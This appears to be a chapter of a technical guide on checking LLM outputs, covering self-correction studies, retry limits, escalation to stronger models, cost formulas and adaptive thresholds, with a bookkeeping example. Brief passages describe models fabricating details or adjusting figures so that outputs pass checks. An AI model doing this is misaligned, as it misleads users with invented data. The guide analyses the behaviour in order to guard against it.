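### Can a model correct its own output?

A model is the least independent judge of its own output. When Huang and colleagues asked models in 2023 to review their answers and try again, without telling them whether the answers were right, accuracy fell. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems dropped from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense dropped from 75.8% to 38.1%, apparently because the request to review its answer pushed it towards another plausible option.

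Earlier studies that reported gains had used the correct answers to stop the model from revising once it was right. With that help, GPT-4 improved to 97.5% on GSM8K. A model that can't tell which of its answers are right will change some right ones as well as some wrong ones.

Newer models do better, depending on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on several kinds of problem. In SAT, the model must find true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE consists of expert-level questions. The table gives some results as percentages of all problems.

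| Model and task | First answer right | Right after review | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, SAT | 97.0 | 100 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE multiple choice | 13.5 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE multiple choice | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

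The gains were largest on SAT, where checking an answer only requires inserting the values into the formula. Code can do this perfectly, so a tiered system can use a deterministic check for SAT and doesn't need self-correction. On the HLE questions, DeepSeek improved overall but abandoned more than half of its originally correct answers, which looks more like answering again than checking.

Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may gain less because they already correct themselves while reasoning. A second pass also takes one or two extra calls, and the study didn't compare it with using those calls for repeated samples. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2023. With nine responses, several copies of a model debating one another got 83.0% right, while a simple majority vote got 88.2%.

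The errors of stronger models may also be harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) describes a shift in research towards training models to correct themselves. Outside information remains useful, since models correct errors more reliably when told where the errors are, according to work summarised in *AhaPro* (2026). Unlike a request to "check your answer", a failed balance test gives the model this kind of information.

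### Adding a judge after the code checks

The code checks in the first example left 941 of the 1,000 rows, 10 of them wrong. If a judge had the same rates here as gpt-4.1 had on hard mathematics, it would flag nine or ten of the wrong rows but also about 140 of the 931 correct ones, so only about one in 16 of its flags would be justified. When errors are rare, the amount of extra work depends more on φ than on β.

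The judge's β would probably be higher too, because the code checks have already removed the easiest errors to detect. The bookkeeper can limit the false alarms by asking the judge only about the purpose of each payment and leaving the dates and amounts to code.

To measure how well this works, the bookkeeper needs gold labels for the purpose field, for example from the client's receipts. Labels from another model could repeat the judge's errors. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate both judges' accuracy and the errors they share. But errors are rare after the code checks. At 10 wrong rows in 941, the bookkeeper would have to label about 7,300 randomly chosen rows to find 78 wrong ones, the number on which the figures for hard mathematics are based.

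## What should happen when a check fails?

When an output fails a check, the system can correct it with code, ask the same model again, pass the item to a stronger model or a person, or return no answer. The right choice depends on why the output failed. Asking again until an output passes is the easiest policy to build, but it can more than double the share of errors among the accepted outputs.

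### The procedure as a state machine

A state machine is a list of states with rules for moving from one to the next. This one handles a single item, such as a row or an invoice:

```
GENERATE   the local model writes an output        -> CHECK
CHECK      code runs every check                   -> ACCEPT if all pass, else CLASSIFY
CLASSIFY   code finds the type of failure          -> REPAIR, RETRY, ESCALATE, PERSON or NO ANSWER
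REPAIR     code corrects the form (once)           -> CHECK
RETRY      the local model tries again (once)      -> CHECK
ESCALATE   a stronger model tries (once)           -> CHECK
PERSON     someone corrects or rejects the item    -> CHECK or NO ANSWER
NO ANSWER  the item stays open, with a reason      -> end
ACCEPT     the output goes to the user             -> end
```

The word "once" sets the retry limit. After at most four failed checks, the item goes to a person or is left without an answer. Without a limit, the loop could run forever on a row that no model can read.

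CHECK runs all the checks again, not only the one that failed, because a change that fixes one field can break another. The stronger model's output goes through the same checks, as do human corrections, which can contain typing errors. But a person must be able to override a check and record why, because otherwise a faulty rule could permanently block a correct row.

NO ANSWER is a useful result if the next program can handle it. The bookkeeper can follow up on "row 31: amount unreadable", but if the accounting software treats a missing amount as zero, it will record the wrong amount for that row.

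A check with no fallback can reduce the number of correct results. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed a coding agent's patches (proposed code changes) for SWE-bench Verified problems, which a second model had scored. With one attempt per problem, rejecting every patch that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the rejected patches were correct and nothing replaced them. This measure counts rejected patches and wrong patches as equally bad, so it doesn't capture the benefit of stopping wrong patches.

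### Matching the action to the failure

| Failure | Example from the bank statement | First action | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong notation | "240,00 €" where the schema requires 240.00 | Code converts it | One retry |
| Malformed output | A missing quotation mark stops the table from parsing | One retry | Stronger model |
| Truncated output | The table ends in the middle of row 31 | Process the statement in two halves | Stronger model |
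| Count mismatch | 47 rows instead of 48 | Reread the source to find the missing row | Stronger model |
| Value not in the source | No line of the statement has this amount | Reread the line | Stronger model |
| Doubtful judgement | A judge rejects the label "business" | Stronger model | Person |
| Missing information | Nothing shows what the camera was for | Person | No answer |
| Conflict within the source | The printed balances contradict each other | Person | No answer |
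| Timeout | The remote model doesn't respond | Safe state | Person |

Rereading also uses up the one retry, but it changes the model's input. The system might send a single line or a sharper scan, since the same prompt with the same page will often produce the same misreading. For a missing row, code can match the 47 rows to the lines of the statement and have the model reread only the unmatched line. Telling the model that there should be 48 rows is riskier, because it can reach that number by duplicating a row.

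A conflict within the source goes to a person because a better reading can't resolve it.

A timeout doesn't show whether the output is right, so the system needs a safe state defined in advance. For the bookkeeper, the statement could stay marked "unchecked" and out of the accounts. A check that didn't run must never count as a pass. Actions need more care than data. If a bank transfer times out, the bank may already have made the payment, so the software should check the transfer's status before trying again.

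Some failures recur. Bernstein's *Tier-3 OpenRouter shadow-mode escalation*, part of the documentation for an open-source coding tool, describes a log that groups failures by type and by the test that failed. When the same pair occurs more often than a set threshold, the tool passes it to the next tier. The bookkeeper could similarly group failures by bank. If ten statements from one bank fail the balance test in a week, the bank has probably changed its layout, and correcting the rule once is better than escalating all ten statements.

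### Repair prompts and locked fields

A repair prompt gives the model its failed output and asks for a correction. The model usually writes the whole object again, so fields that were fine can change. Here, the statement shows a payment to Foto Klein on 14 March, and the first row has an impossible date:

```json
{"date": "2026-03-41", "payee": "Foto Klein", "amount": -240.00, "purpose": null}
{"date": "2026-03-14", "payee": "Foto Klein GmbH", "amount": -240.00, "purpose": "business"}
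```

The second row shows the model's repair. The model corrected the date, but it also added a legal form to the payee's name that the statement doesn't show, and it replaced the `null` that would have sent the purpose to a person with a guess. The new payee and purpose both pass the schema.

The remedy is to lock every field that has already passed:

1. Code records which fields failed.
2. The schema for the retry contains only those fields, so the model can't return any others.
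3. Code inserts the new values into the original row.
4. Code runs all the checks on the combined row.

A locked field can pass its checks and still be wrong. If the model read the wrong line of the statement, the date, payee and amount all belong to another transaction, and correcting only the date would mix details from two transactions. Checking the corrected row against a single line of the statement catches this, and the model should redo the whole row. When a sum check fails, the running balance can usually narrow the error down to one row, and code can lock the rest.

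The wording of the prompt matters too. "Read line 12 again" is better than "The total is 45.80 euros too high", because a model given the discrepancy may adjust the figures to remove it, as in the earlier bookkeeping test. Leaving the total out of the prompt also means the sum can still be used to check the new answer.

### When a retry does more harm than good

Checks sometimes flag correct outputs, and a retry can make these wrong. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) gives a rule for when retrying is worthwhile. Let *R* be the share of wrong flagged outputs that a retry repairs, *D* the share of correct flagged outputs that it damages, and π the share of flagged outputs that are wrong. For *N* flagged outputs, retrying repairs *N*π*R* and damages *N*(1 − π)*D*. It repairs more outputs than it damages only if π is greater than *D*/(*R* + *D*).

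Hegde tested this on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old model that got 27.8% of them right at the first attempt. A detector that looked for inconsistencies in the reasoning flagged 540 answers, and 87.6% of those were wrong. The retries repaired 58 wrong answers and damaged 50 right ones. That makes *R* about 12% and *D* about 75%, so π had to exceed 86% for retrying to help, and the detector's 87.6% was only just above that. The net gain of eight answers was not statistically significant. Hegde estimates that even a perfect detector would have gained only 66 answers from the same number of retries, because the model could rarely solve a question it had just got wrong.

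A current model should repair far more than 12% of its errors on such questions, but the rule still applies. In the first example, the checks stopped 59 rows, of which 40 were wrong, so π was 68%. If a retry repairs half of the wrong rows and damages a tenth of the correct ones, the threshold is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. Retrying would repair 20 rows and damage about two.

A check can itself introduce an error. Suppose the rent rises from 850 to 900 euros, and a range rule based on past payments rejects the correct amount. If the repair prompt tells the model that 900 is out of range, the model may write 850, which passes the rule. The prompt should therefore allow the model to confirm its original value. If the model rereads the line and gets 900 again, the row should go to a person, who can accept the value and update the range.

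### The retry trap

Retries also raise the share of errors among accepted outputs when some items are much harder than others. Suppose a model processes 100 items. It gets 2% of the 90 easy ones wrong and 90% of the 10 hard ones. The check has a β of 20% and a φ of zero, and attempts at the same item are independent.

On the first attempt, the model gets 88.2 easy items right on average, and 0.36 of its 1.8 wrong ones pass. It gets one hard item right, and 1.8 of its nine wrong ones pass. The system accepts about 91 items, of which about two are wrong. It then retries the items that failed:

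| Attempt | Accepted on this attempt | Wrong among these | Accepted so far | Wrong among all accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.4 | 2.4% | 91.4 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 3.4 | 38% | 94.8 | 3.7% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 63% | 96.3 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 64% | 97.3 | 5.2% |

The check is equally good on every attempt. An accepted hard item has a 64% chance of being wrong whether it passes on the first attempt or the fourth. But the mix of items changes, because almost all the easy ones pass on the first attempt and the retries are mostly hard ones.

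*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the general formula. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and *b* the chance that it is wrong and passes. The first accepted attempt is wrong with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*), and reaching it takes an average of 1/(*a* + *b*) attempts. For the hard items, *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the accepted attempt is wrong 64% of the time and takes an average of 3.6 attempts to reach. For the easy items, the figures are 0.4% and just over one attempt.

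The first retry adds about 2.1 correct items and 1.3 wrong ones. The second adds 0.5 correct items and 0.9 wrong ones, so it makes the result worse if a wrong item does as much harm as a correct one does good. That is why we allow only one retry here. If β were zero, every accepted retry would be correct, and the only downside of further retries would be the time and compute they use.

Escalating after the first failure can work better than retrying locally. Suppose the stronger model gets 2% of easy items and 30% of hard ones wrong, and the check works equally well on its outputs. The system then accepts about 98 items, 2.6% of them wrong, though each escalated item costs more than a local retry.

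### What experiments on retries found

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows how retrying until a check passes can let wrong answers through. Models wrote 200 solutions to each programming problem in HumanEval, a public benchmark. A solution was accepted if it passed the original tests, and counted as correct if it passed the more thorough tests in HumanEval+. As the number of attempts rose, a larger share of the accepted solutions were wrong, because the models solved the easy problems early and tended to produce false passes on the hard ones.

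Stroebl and colleagues then gave one point for a correct solution, deducted points for a wrong one that passed, and gave zero when there was no solution. When the deduction was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, even with free compute. For some weak models the best limit was zero, meaning it was better not to use the model at all. The study covered only programming, and the effect was much more gradual for some models than for others.

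*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a later paper on training models on mathematics, supports the main result. Human experts rechecked answers that had passed an automatic check and found that answers were wrong more often when the problem had needed more attempts. Models used as judges underestimated the error rate.

Iyengar also repeated part of the 2024 work and turned it into a method for planning how many attempts to make. In one of the datasets, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average MATH problem in 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them at least once. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

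The two studies seem to disagree on whether more attempts can hurt because they score wrong answers differently. In Iyengar's formula, the chance of delivering a correct answer levels off with more attempts but never falls. The formula treats no answer and a wrong answer as equally bad, while Stroebl and colleagues deduct points only for a wrong one. In the example with 100 items, correct outputs rise from 89 to 92 over four attempts, while wrong ones rise from about two to five. Stroebl and colleagues' 2024 scoring fits bookkeeping better, because an open row is usually better for a bookkeeper than a wrong one.

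Extra attempts can still help when the check accepts few wrong outputs. On CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, the tests rarely accepted a wrong program. In Iyengar's study, stopping at the first accepted program and using the saved attempts on unsolved problems raised the success rate by 0.56 percentage points on average.

*AOI* (2026), a study of AI agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems, illustrates how quickly the benefit of extra runs shrinks. The agents solved 31.4% of cases with one run, 51.2% with two, 58.1% with three and 66.3% with five, counting a case as solved if any run succeeded. A real system would match the figures for multiple runs only if its check always picked a successful run. The paper recommends two runs where cost matters.

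### Handing single steps to a stronger model

When one step of a task looks doubtful, an agent can hand over just that step to a stronger model. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, tested this with a system called StepGate. A small local model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, proposes each action, such as a search in a calendar or an email. Before the agent acts, a statistical model estimates the chance that the action is wrong, using token probabilities, schema checks, agreement between repeated samples, earlier errors and how risky the action is. If the chance is low, the agent acts. If it is moderate, the local model gets one more try, and if it is high, the step goes to the stronger model.

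The stronger model was Qwen2.5 7B, which stood in for a cloud model. The first test had 52 single-step tasks, and the second had 100 tasks with about four steps each. "Tokens" in the table means the average number of tokens the stronger model read and wrote per single-step task.

| Policy | Single-step success | Steps escalated | Tokens | Multi-step success | Steps escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
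| Local model only | 67.3% | 0% | 0 | 48% | 0% |
| Random escalation | 75.4% | 33.8% | 158.5 | 60% | 30% |
| One decision for the whole task | 73.1% | 42.3% | 266.2 | 57% | 30% |
| Escalation when samples disagree | 82.7% | 38.5% | 175.2 | 66% | 38% |
| StepGate | 82.7% | 30.8% | 134.5 | 69% | 30% |
| Stronger model only | 92.3% | 100% | 475.0 | 82% | 100% |

In the multi-step test, StepGate gained 21 points over the local model and random escalation gained 12, so more than half of the benefit came from using the stronger model at all rather than from choosing the right steps. The nine-point difference between the two could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 18.8. StepGate's advantage over a single decision for the whole task is better supported, with an interval from 2 to 22 points.

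The stronger model recovered failed steps far more often for some types of failure than others. Younesi counted malformed outputs, missing arguments, wrong values and calls to a tool when none was suitable as separate types, though some had few cases. A high chance of failure is therefore not enough reason to escalate to the stronger model. If the stronger model has rarely corrected a certain type of failure in the logged cases, those items should go straight to a person.

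The stronger model also failed 7.7% of the single-step tasks on its own, so its answers need a fresh check, with the check's β measured separately for them. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the HumanEval tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This fits the earlier finding that a judge accepts more of a better model's errors. Stroebl and colleagues found that a weak model's accepted programs can still be wrong more often, because it writes many more wrong ones.

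If a check gives a score rather than just a pass or fail, adjusting its threshold may help. Iyengar used 19 scoring models to check wrong answers from two models, one stronger than the other. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the stronger model's wrong answers more often than the weaker model's. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each of the two models, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine did.

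### What to send to the stronger model

The stronger model needs the relevant part of the source, the required output format and, often, the failed output and the reason it failed. For the count mismatch, it needs the unmatched line and the schema for one row, not the whole statement. StepGate's handoff contains the current goal, the tools that could be used, a short summary of the situation, the proposed action, the estimated uncertainty and risk, and only the earlier results the step requires.

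Including the failed output can anchor the stronger model, keeping it too close to the earlier answer. StepGate's handoffs include the local model's proposal, but Younesi didn't compare them with handoffs that leave it out, so the results don't show how large this effect is.

A stronger model is probably least likely to repeat a mistake when code has located it, for example by giving the position of a missing bracket in a malformed table. The risk is greater for judgements. If the laptop model labelled a dentist's bill "business" and gave a plausible reason, the stronger model may accept that reason. For such items, the system can send only the source, ask for a new answer, and have code compare the two answers. Agreement is some evidence that the label is right, though models often share errors.

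The reason given for a failure can also be wrong. Telling the stronger model "this amount failed the range check" is better than telling it "this amount is wrong", because the first wording lets it confirm the amount if it is correct.

### When data may not leave the device

A confidential item, like the hospital letter, can go only to a larger model under the organisation's control or to an authorised person. If neither is available, the item ends as NO ANSWER. The software should enforce this rule, because a cloud model configured as an ordinary fallback will receive the data at the first failed check. local-agent's *local agent* describes an open-source program that automatically routes only to local models and requires explicit confirmation before it uses a cloud model.

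A larger local model can be a good substitute for escalation. In Younesi's single-step test, Qwen2.5 3B solved 88.5% of the 52 tasks without escalating to the stronger model, while the 1.5B model solved 82.7% with StepGate's help, a difference of only three tasks. The 3B model needed about 6 GB of memory instead of 3 GB and took 1.15 seconds per step, compared with 0.78 for StepGate.

Sending less data reduces exposure but does not eliminate it. StepGate cut the stronger model's tokens by 72%, almost entirely by escalating fewer steps, since each escalated step still used about 437 tokens. Younesi warns that a token count does not guarantee privacy. A single line from a bank statement can reveal a medical payment, so removing the account number may not be enough.

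Another option is to keep the documents local and send a cloud model only a description of them. In SRLabs' *beyond fable*, a cloud model plans a security review of a program from its file names, database structure and similar metadata, while a local model reads the source code. The cloud model then combines the findings into a report. SRLabs points out that metadata can reveal internal names and how the system works, so it is accurate to promise only that the source code stays local. Similarly, a bookkeeper could give a cloud model an invented statement in a bank's layout, ask it to write a parser, and run the parser locally on the real statements.

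### What to log

For each step, the log should record the item, the attempt number, the model and its version, the check that failed, the action taken and any fields that changed. The attempt number matters because outputs accepted on a late attempt are more likely to be wrong. Failed outputs often contain parts of the source, so a log of confidential items needs the same protection as the documents.

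Retries can also happen outside the state machine. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage done by AI agents, describes this in its own test software. The code that calls the model makes up to three tries, retrying after any error. A retry after a failed connection draws a new random answer, and the records don't show the individual tries. The paper argues that this didn't affect its measurements. In a tiered system, however, two attempts with up to three tries each can make six calls to the model, while the log shows only two.

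### An open-source example

local-offload's *offload-harness* (2026) documents a program that implements much of this procedure. It gives routine work, such as extracting fields or sorting tickets, to models on the user's own computer:

1. Code shortens long inputs and builds a grammar for the output. Inputs that are still too long go back to the caller.
2. A small model handles classification and yes-or-no questions, and a medium one handles summaries and extraction.
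3. Code parses the output, compares it with the schema and checks that each extracted value appears word for word in the source.
4. For classification and yes-or-no questions, code also compares the probabilities of the allowed answers before the grammar masks any tokens, which avoids the distortion that masking causes.
5. After a failure, the program allows one retry by default, then tries a larger local model.
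6. If that fails too, the program returns `"deferred": true` with a reason, and the caller has to do the task.

The program treats technical faults separately from poor answers, which don't trip its circuit breaker (a switch that stops further calls to a failing service). The breaker routes around a model that keeps timing out or running out of memory. By default, a request times out after 120 seconds.

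Apart from one optional tool, the program never calls a cloud model. But it is meant for AI coding agents, many of which run on cloud models, and it returns deferred tasks to the agent. Confidential text can therefore reach the cloud through the agent. To prevent this, the bookkeeper would have to send deferred tasks to a person instead.

Applied literally, the word-for-word check rejects the date 2026-03-14 if it appears in the statement as "14 March 2026". To avoid this, the model can copy the date as printed and code can convert it afterwards.

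The documentation includes a command for testing the program on labelled examples but gives no accuracy figures, and no independent evaluation was found. It lists one model as the default for escalation, but a note on the code gives another, so users may need to check their logs to see which model answered.

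## When does escalation pay, and where should the thresholds be set?

Escalation is worthwhile when the errors it removes would cost more than the extra calls to the stronger model. In the example below, a cascade costs less than a fifth as much as sending everything to the stronger model and delivers only slightly more errors. It also shows why running cost alone is a bad guide, since a check that misses more errors makes the system cheaper to run.

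### The formulas for one escalation step

An output goes to the stronger model in two cases. Either it is wrong and the check catches it, which happens for a share *q*(1 − β) of all items, or it is correct and the check raises a false alarm, which happens for a share (1 − *q*)φ. The escalation rate is the sum:

*E* = *q*(1 − β) + (1 − *q*)φ

A wrong output can also reach the user in two ways. The check may miss it, or the item may go up and come back wrong. If *s* is the share of escalated items that the stronger model gets wrong, the delivered error is:

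*D* = *q*β + *E* × *s*

Every item incurs the cost *c* of the local run and the check, and escalated items also incur the price *C* of the stronger model:

cost per item = *c* + *E* × *C*

Suppose the laptop model gets 10% of rows wrong, and the check misses 20% of the wrong rows and rejects 5% of the correct ones. The stronger model gets 5% of the escalated rows wrong. The local run and check together cost 0.1 cent, and the stronger model costs 2 cents.

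Of 1,000 rows, 100 are wrong. The check catches 80 and misses 20. It also rejects 45 of the 900 correct rows, so 125 rows go to the stronger model and the escalation rate *E* is 12.5%. The stronger model gets about six of those wrong. Together with the 20 missed rows, about 26 of the delivered rows are wrong, or 2.6%. The average row costs 0.1 + 0.125 × 2 = 0.35 cent.

If β rises to 40%, the check escalates only 105 rows. The cost falls to 0.31 cent, but *D* rises to 4.5%. The worse check would look like an improvement on a dashboard that shows only cost and escalation rate.

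A better local model lowers both cost and errors as long as β stays the same. Halving *q* to 5% lowers *D* to 1.4% and the cost to 0.28 cent per row. But model judges tend to miss more of a better model's errors. If β doubles to 40% while *q* halves, *D* is 2.4%, hardly better than before.

### Adding the cost of a delivered error

Let *L* be the cost of one wrong row that reaches the user, including the time to find and correct it. The total cost per row is then *c* + *E* × *C* + *D* × *L*. The table shows this cost in cents for four policies. Here we assume that the check costs almost nothing and that the stronger model gets 2% of rows wrong when it is used for everything. Its error rate on escalated rows is higher, at 5%, because those rows are harder than average.

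| Policy | Running cost | Wrong rows delivered | Total if an error costs 1 cent | Total at 10 cents | Total at 5 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model only | 0.10 | 10% | 0.20 | 1.10 | 50.1 |
| Cascade, β = 20% | 0.35 | 2.6% | 0.38 | 0.61 | 13.5 |
| Cascade, β = 40% | 0.31 | 4.5% | 0.36 | 0.76 | 22.9 |
| Stronger model only | 2.00 | 2.0% | 2.02 | 2.20 | 12.0 |

The cascade with the better check is the cheapest policy if an error costs between about 3.4 cents and 2.64 euros. Below that range, it is cheaper to accept the local model's errors. Above it, the small difference in *D* justifies paying for the stronger model on every row. Most bookkeeping errors take a minute or two to correct, so their cost falls within the range, but a payment to the wrong company costs more.

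Catching one more wrong row takes one call to the stronger model and removes 1 − *s* errors on average, so each error avoided costs *C*/(1 − *s*), or 2.1 cents, whatever *q* and β are. The weaker check therefore saves money overall only if an error costs less than 2.1 cents. The 45 false alarms in the example cost 90 cents and avoid no errors. They also turn about two correct rows into errors, because the stronger model gets some of those rows wrong.

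Escalating a single row that has failed its check pays if *L*(π − *s*) is greater than *C*, where π is the chance that the row is wrong. In the example, 80 of the 125 failed rows are wrong, so π is 64% and escalating pays if *L* is more than 3.4 cents.

Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) derive a more general version of this rule in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, a mainly analytical preprint, and warn of a common mistake in applying it. When the check fails, the system has already paid for the local run, so the expected gain from escalating has to cover the full price of the next call. Some implementations only require it to cover the difference between the two prices. If the local run costs 1 cent, the stronger model costs 2 cents and the expected gain is 1.5 cents, those implementations will escalate and lose half a cent on average.

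### Break-even and the price gap

Leaving errors aside, the cascade is cheaper than sending everything to the stronger model when *c* + *E* × *C* is less than *C*, that is, when *E* is below 1 − *c*/*C*. In the example, the cascade would still be cheaper with 94% of rows escalated. If the local run cost half as much as the stronger model, the limit would be 50%.

Elbakoury and colleagues use a hypothetical price list that they describe as within the range of commercial prices in September 2026:

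| Model class | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Small | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| Medium | $2 | $12 |
| Frontier | $5 | $30 |

At these prices, a request with 600 input and 400 output tokens costs 0.06 cents on the small model and 1.5 cents on the frontier model, or 25 times as much. The prices are not those of any named product, so a buyer would have to repeat the calculation with current ones.

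With a price gap this large, the escalation rate matters more than the gap. Using the stronger model alone costs 1/(*c*/*C* + *E*) times as much as the cascade. At an escalation rate *E* of 12.5%, that multiple is 5.7 for the example's price ratio of 20 and 6.1 for a ratio of 25. Even a free local model would raise the multiple only to 8.

The formulas can mislead if *C* and *s* are averages over all items, because escalated items differ from the rest and are often longer. In one calculation by Elbakoury and colleagues, a router sends 2% of requests to a model that is 25 times as expensive per token. If all requests are equally long, the system costs about a seventeenth as much as using the expensive model for everything. If that 2% needs 100 times as many tokens as the other requests, the system saves only about a third.

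Escalated items are also harder than average. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard. The small model answers all the easy ones correctly, and a perfect check escalates only the hard ones. The large model gets every easy question right but only 20% of the hard ones, so its overall accuracy is 60%. If we assumed the same 60% accuracy on the escalated questions, we would predict that the cascade gets 80% right. It actually gets 60% right, because the large model receives only the hard half. Both *C* and *s* should therefore be estimated from a sample of escalated items.

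### Two thresholds for a score

Many checks, including most model judges, return a score instead of a pass or fail. Kiyani and colleagues studied how to use these scores when a reliable but expensive "strong" check, such as human inspection, is also available. They proved that the best policy has two thresholds. The system rejects outputs that score below the lower threshold, accepts those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the strong check.

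The proof compares the expected losses from accepting the output, rejecting it and running the strong check. Let the score *w* be the chance that the output is right, and let the strong check have a loss of 1. If a wrong acceptance has a loss of *a*, accepting has an expected loss of *a*(1 − *w*). If a wrong rejection has a loss of *b*, rejecting has an expected loss of *b* × *w*. Accepting has the lowest expected loss when *w* is above 1 − 1/*a*, and rejecting has the lowest when *w* is below 1/*b*.

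Suppose it costs 20 cents for a person to check one row, 4 euros to let a wrong row into the accounts and 1 euro to throw away a correct row. Then *a* is 20 and *b* is 5, so the system should accept above 0.95, reject below 0.20 and send the rest to the person. The upper threshold is Chow's 1957 rule with the strong check as the alternative to accepting. If errors cost so little that the lower threshold exceeds the upper one, the strong check is never worth its cost.

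This works only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that 80% of the outputs with a score of 0.8 are right. But calibration isn't enough. Suppose 90% of outputs are right and the weak check gives every output a score of 0.9. The scores are perfectly calibrated, yet every output falls between the thresholds and needs the strong check.

A useful check also has to be *sharp*, meaning that many of its scores are near 0 or 1. Suppose another check gives 90% of the rows a score of 0.99 and the other 10% a score of 0.09. If these scores are calibrated, the average is still 0.9, but no row needs the strong check. The expected cost per row falls from 20 cents to 4.5 cents, all of which comes from occasional wrong decisions.

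Elbakoury and colleagues make the same point about choosing between two models. If a cheap model is right 90% of the time, an expensive one is right 99% of the time, and there is no way to tell easy requests from hard ones, reaching 98% accuracy means sending 89% of requests to the expensive model. If the expensive model costs 25 times as much per request, this is only about a tenth cheaper than sending it every request.

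### Adjusting the thresholds during use

Real scores are rarely calibrated, and their meaning changes when the documents or the model change. Kiyani and colleagues therefore also designed an algorithm that doesn't assume calibration. The user sets a target for each of two rates: the share of wrong outputs that the system accepts without a strong check, and the share of correct outputs that it rejects without one. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

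1. The cheap check scores the output.
2. If the score lies between the thresholds, the strong check decides.
3. If the score is above the upper threshold, the system accepts the output, except that it runs the strong check on a small random share of these cases and follows the result. It treats scores below the lower threshold in the same way, rejecting most outputs and checking a few.
4. When a strong check finds a wrong output, the upper threshold moves. It rises if the output scored above it and falls slightly if not.
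5. When a strong check finds a correct output, the lower threshold moves. It falls if the output scored below it and rises slightly if not.

The size of each move depends on the target and on how likely the output was to get a strong check. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, a wrong output between the thresholds lowers the upper threshold by 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001. A wrong output above the upper threshold raises it by 0.01 × 0.90, or 0.009, divided by the chance of a random check. If that chance is 5%, the threshold rises by 0.009 / 0.05 = 0.18, because each error found this way represents about 20 errors. The moves balance when the share of wrong outputs that score above the upper threshold equals the 10% target.

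Without the random checks, the algorithm could get stuck with an upper threshold that is too low. The system would accept almost every output, and no strong check would reveal the errors among the accepted ones, so the algorithm would not raise the threshold.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on small Sudoku puzzles, with a model proposing one digit at a time. One wrong digit often makes a puzzle unsolvable. The table's last column compares each row with the one above it.

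| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle | Extra strong checks per additional puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 | – |
| Both targets at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 | 23 |
| Both targets at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 | 26 |
| Both targets at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 | 81 |
| Strong check on every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 | 223 |

With targets of 1%, the algorithm came within about a point of the best possible result with 46% fewer strong checks. But the last column suggests that most users should stop before 1%, since the step from 5% to 1% takes three times as many checks per solved puzzle as the previous step. A one-point difference could also be due to chance. The savings were smaller on the hardest level of a mathematics test, where scores from the weak checks were less decisive. Accuracy there was 60% with 2 strong checks per problem and 63.5% with 2.8.

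Kiyani and colleagues also prove that the two error rates stay within a margin of their targets, whatever the order of the items and however bad the initial check is, but this margin can be large. With a step size of 0.01, random checks on 5% of the decided items and 95% confidence, their formula gives a margin of 59 percentage points after 1,000 wrong outputs and about 4 points after 100,000. If 10% of outputs are wrong, it takes a million outputs to reach 100,000 wrong ones. The measured error rates were much closer to their targets than the proof guarantees. In the mathematics tests with targets of 5%, they ended between 4.3% and 5.3%.

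The guarantee also holds only on average across all items. Suppose that of 100 wrong rows, 90 have a misread amount and 10 have a wrong category. A system that catches every misread amount and accepts every wrong category meets a 10% target exactly. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a model is right 99% of the time but fails on every question about drug interactions.

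One remedy is to keep a separate threshold for each kind of item, though collecting enough strong checks then takes longest for the rarest kinds. For a small group of dangerous items, a rule that always sends them to the strong check is simpler and doesn't depend on a score.

### Choosing among several checkers

A system may have several cheap checkers, none of which is best for every item. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the algorithm to this case. Each checker has its own pair of thresholds and a weight, and the system picks one checker per item at random, with probability proportional to its weight. When a strong check reveals the right verdict, the chosen checker loses more weight the further its score was from that verdict. Every checker also loses weight according to its price, so an expensive one keeps its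 share of the picks only if its scores are more accurate.

Hajihashemi and Shen tested this with two small models, Qwen2 1.5B and Qwen2.5 3B, as checkers of answers from GPT-4o mini. One strong check had a cost of 1, compared with 0.1 for the smaller checker and 0.2 for the larger one. The comparison systems each used one checker with the algorithm by Kiyani and colleagues. The target for false accepts was 20%.

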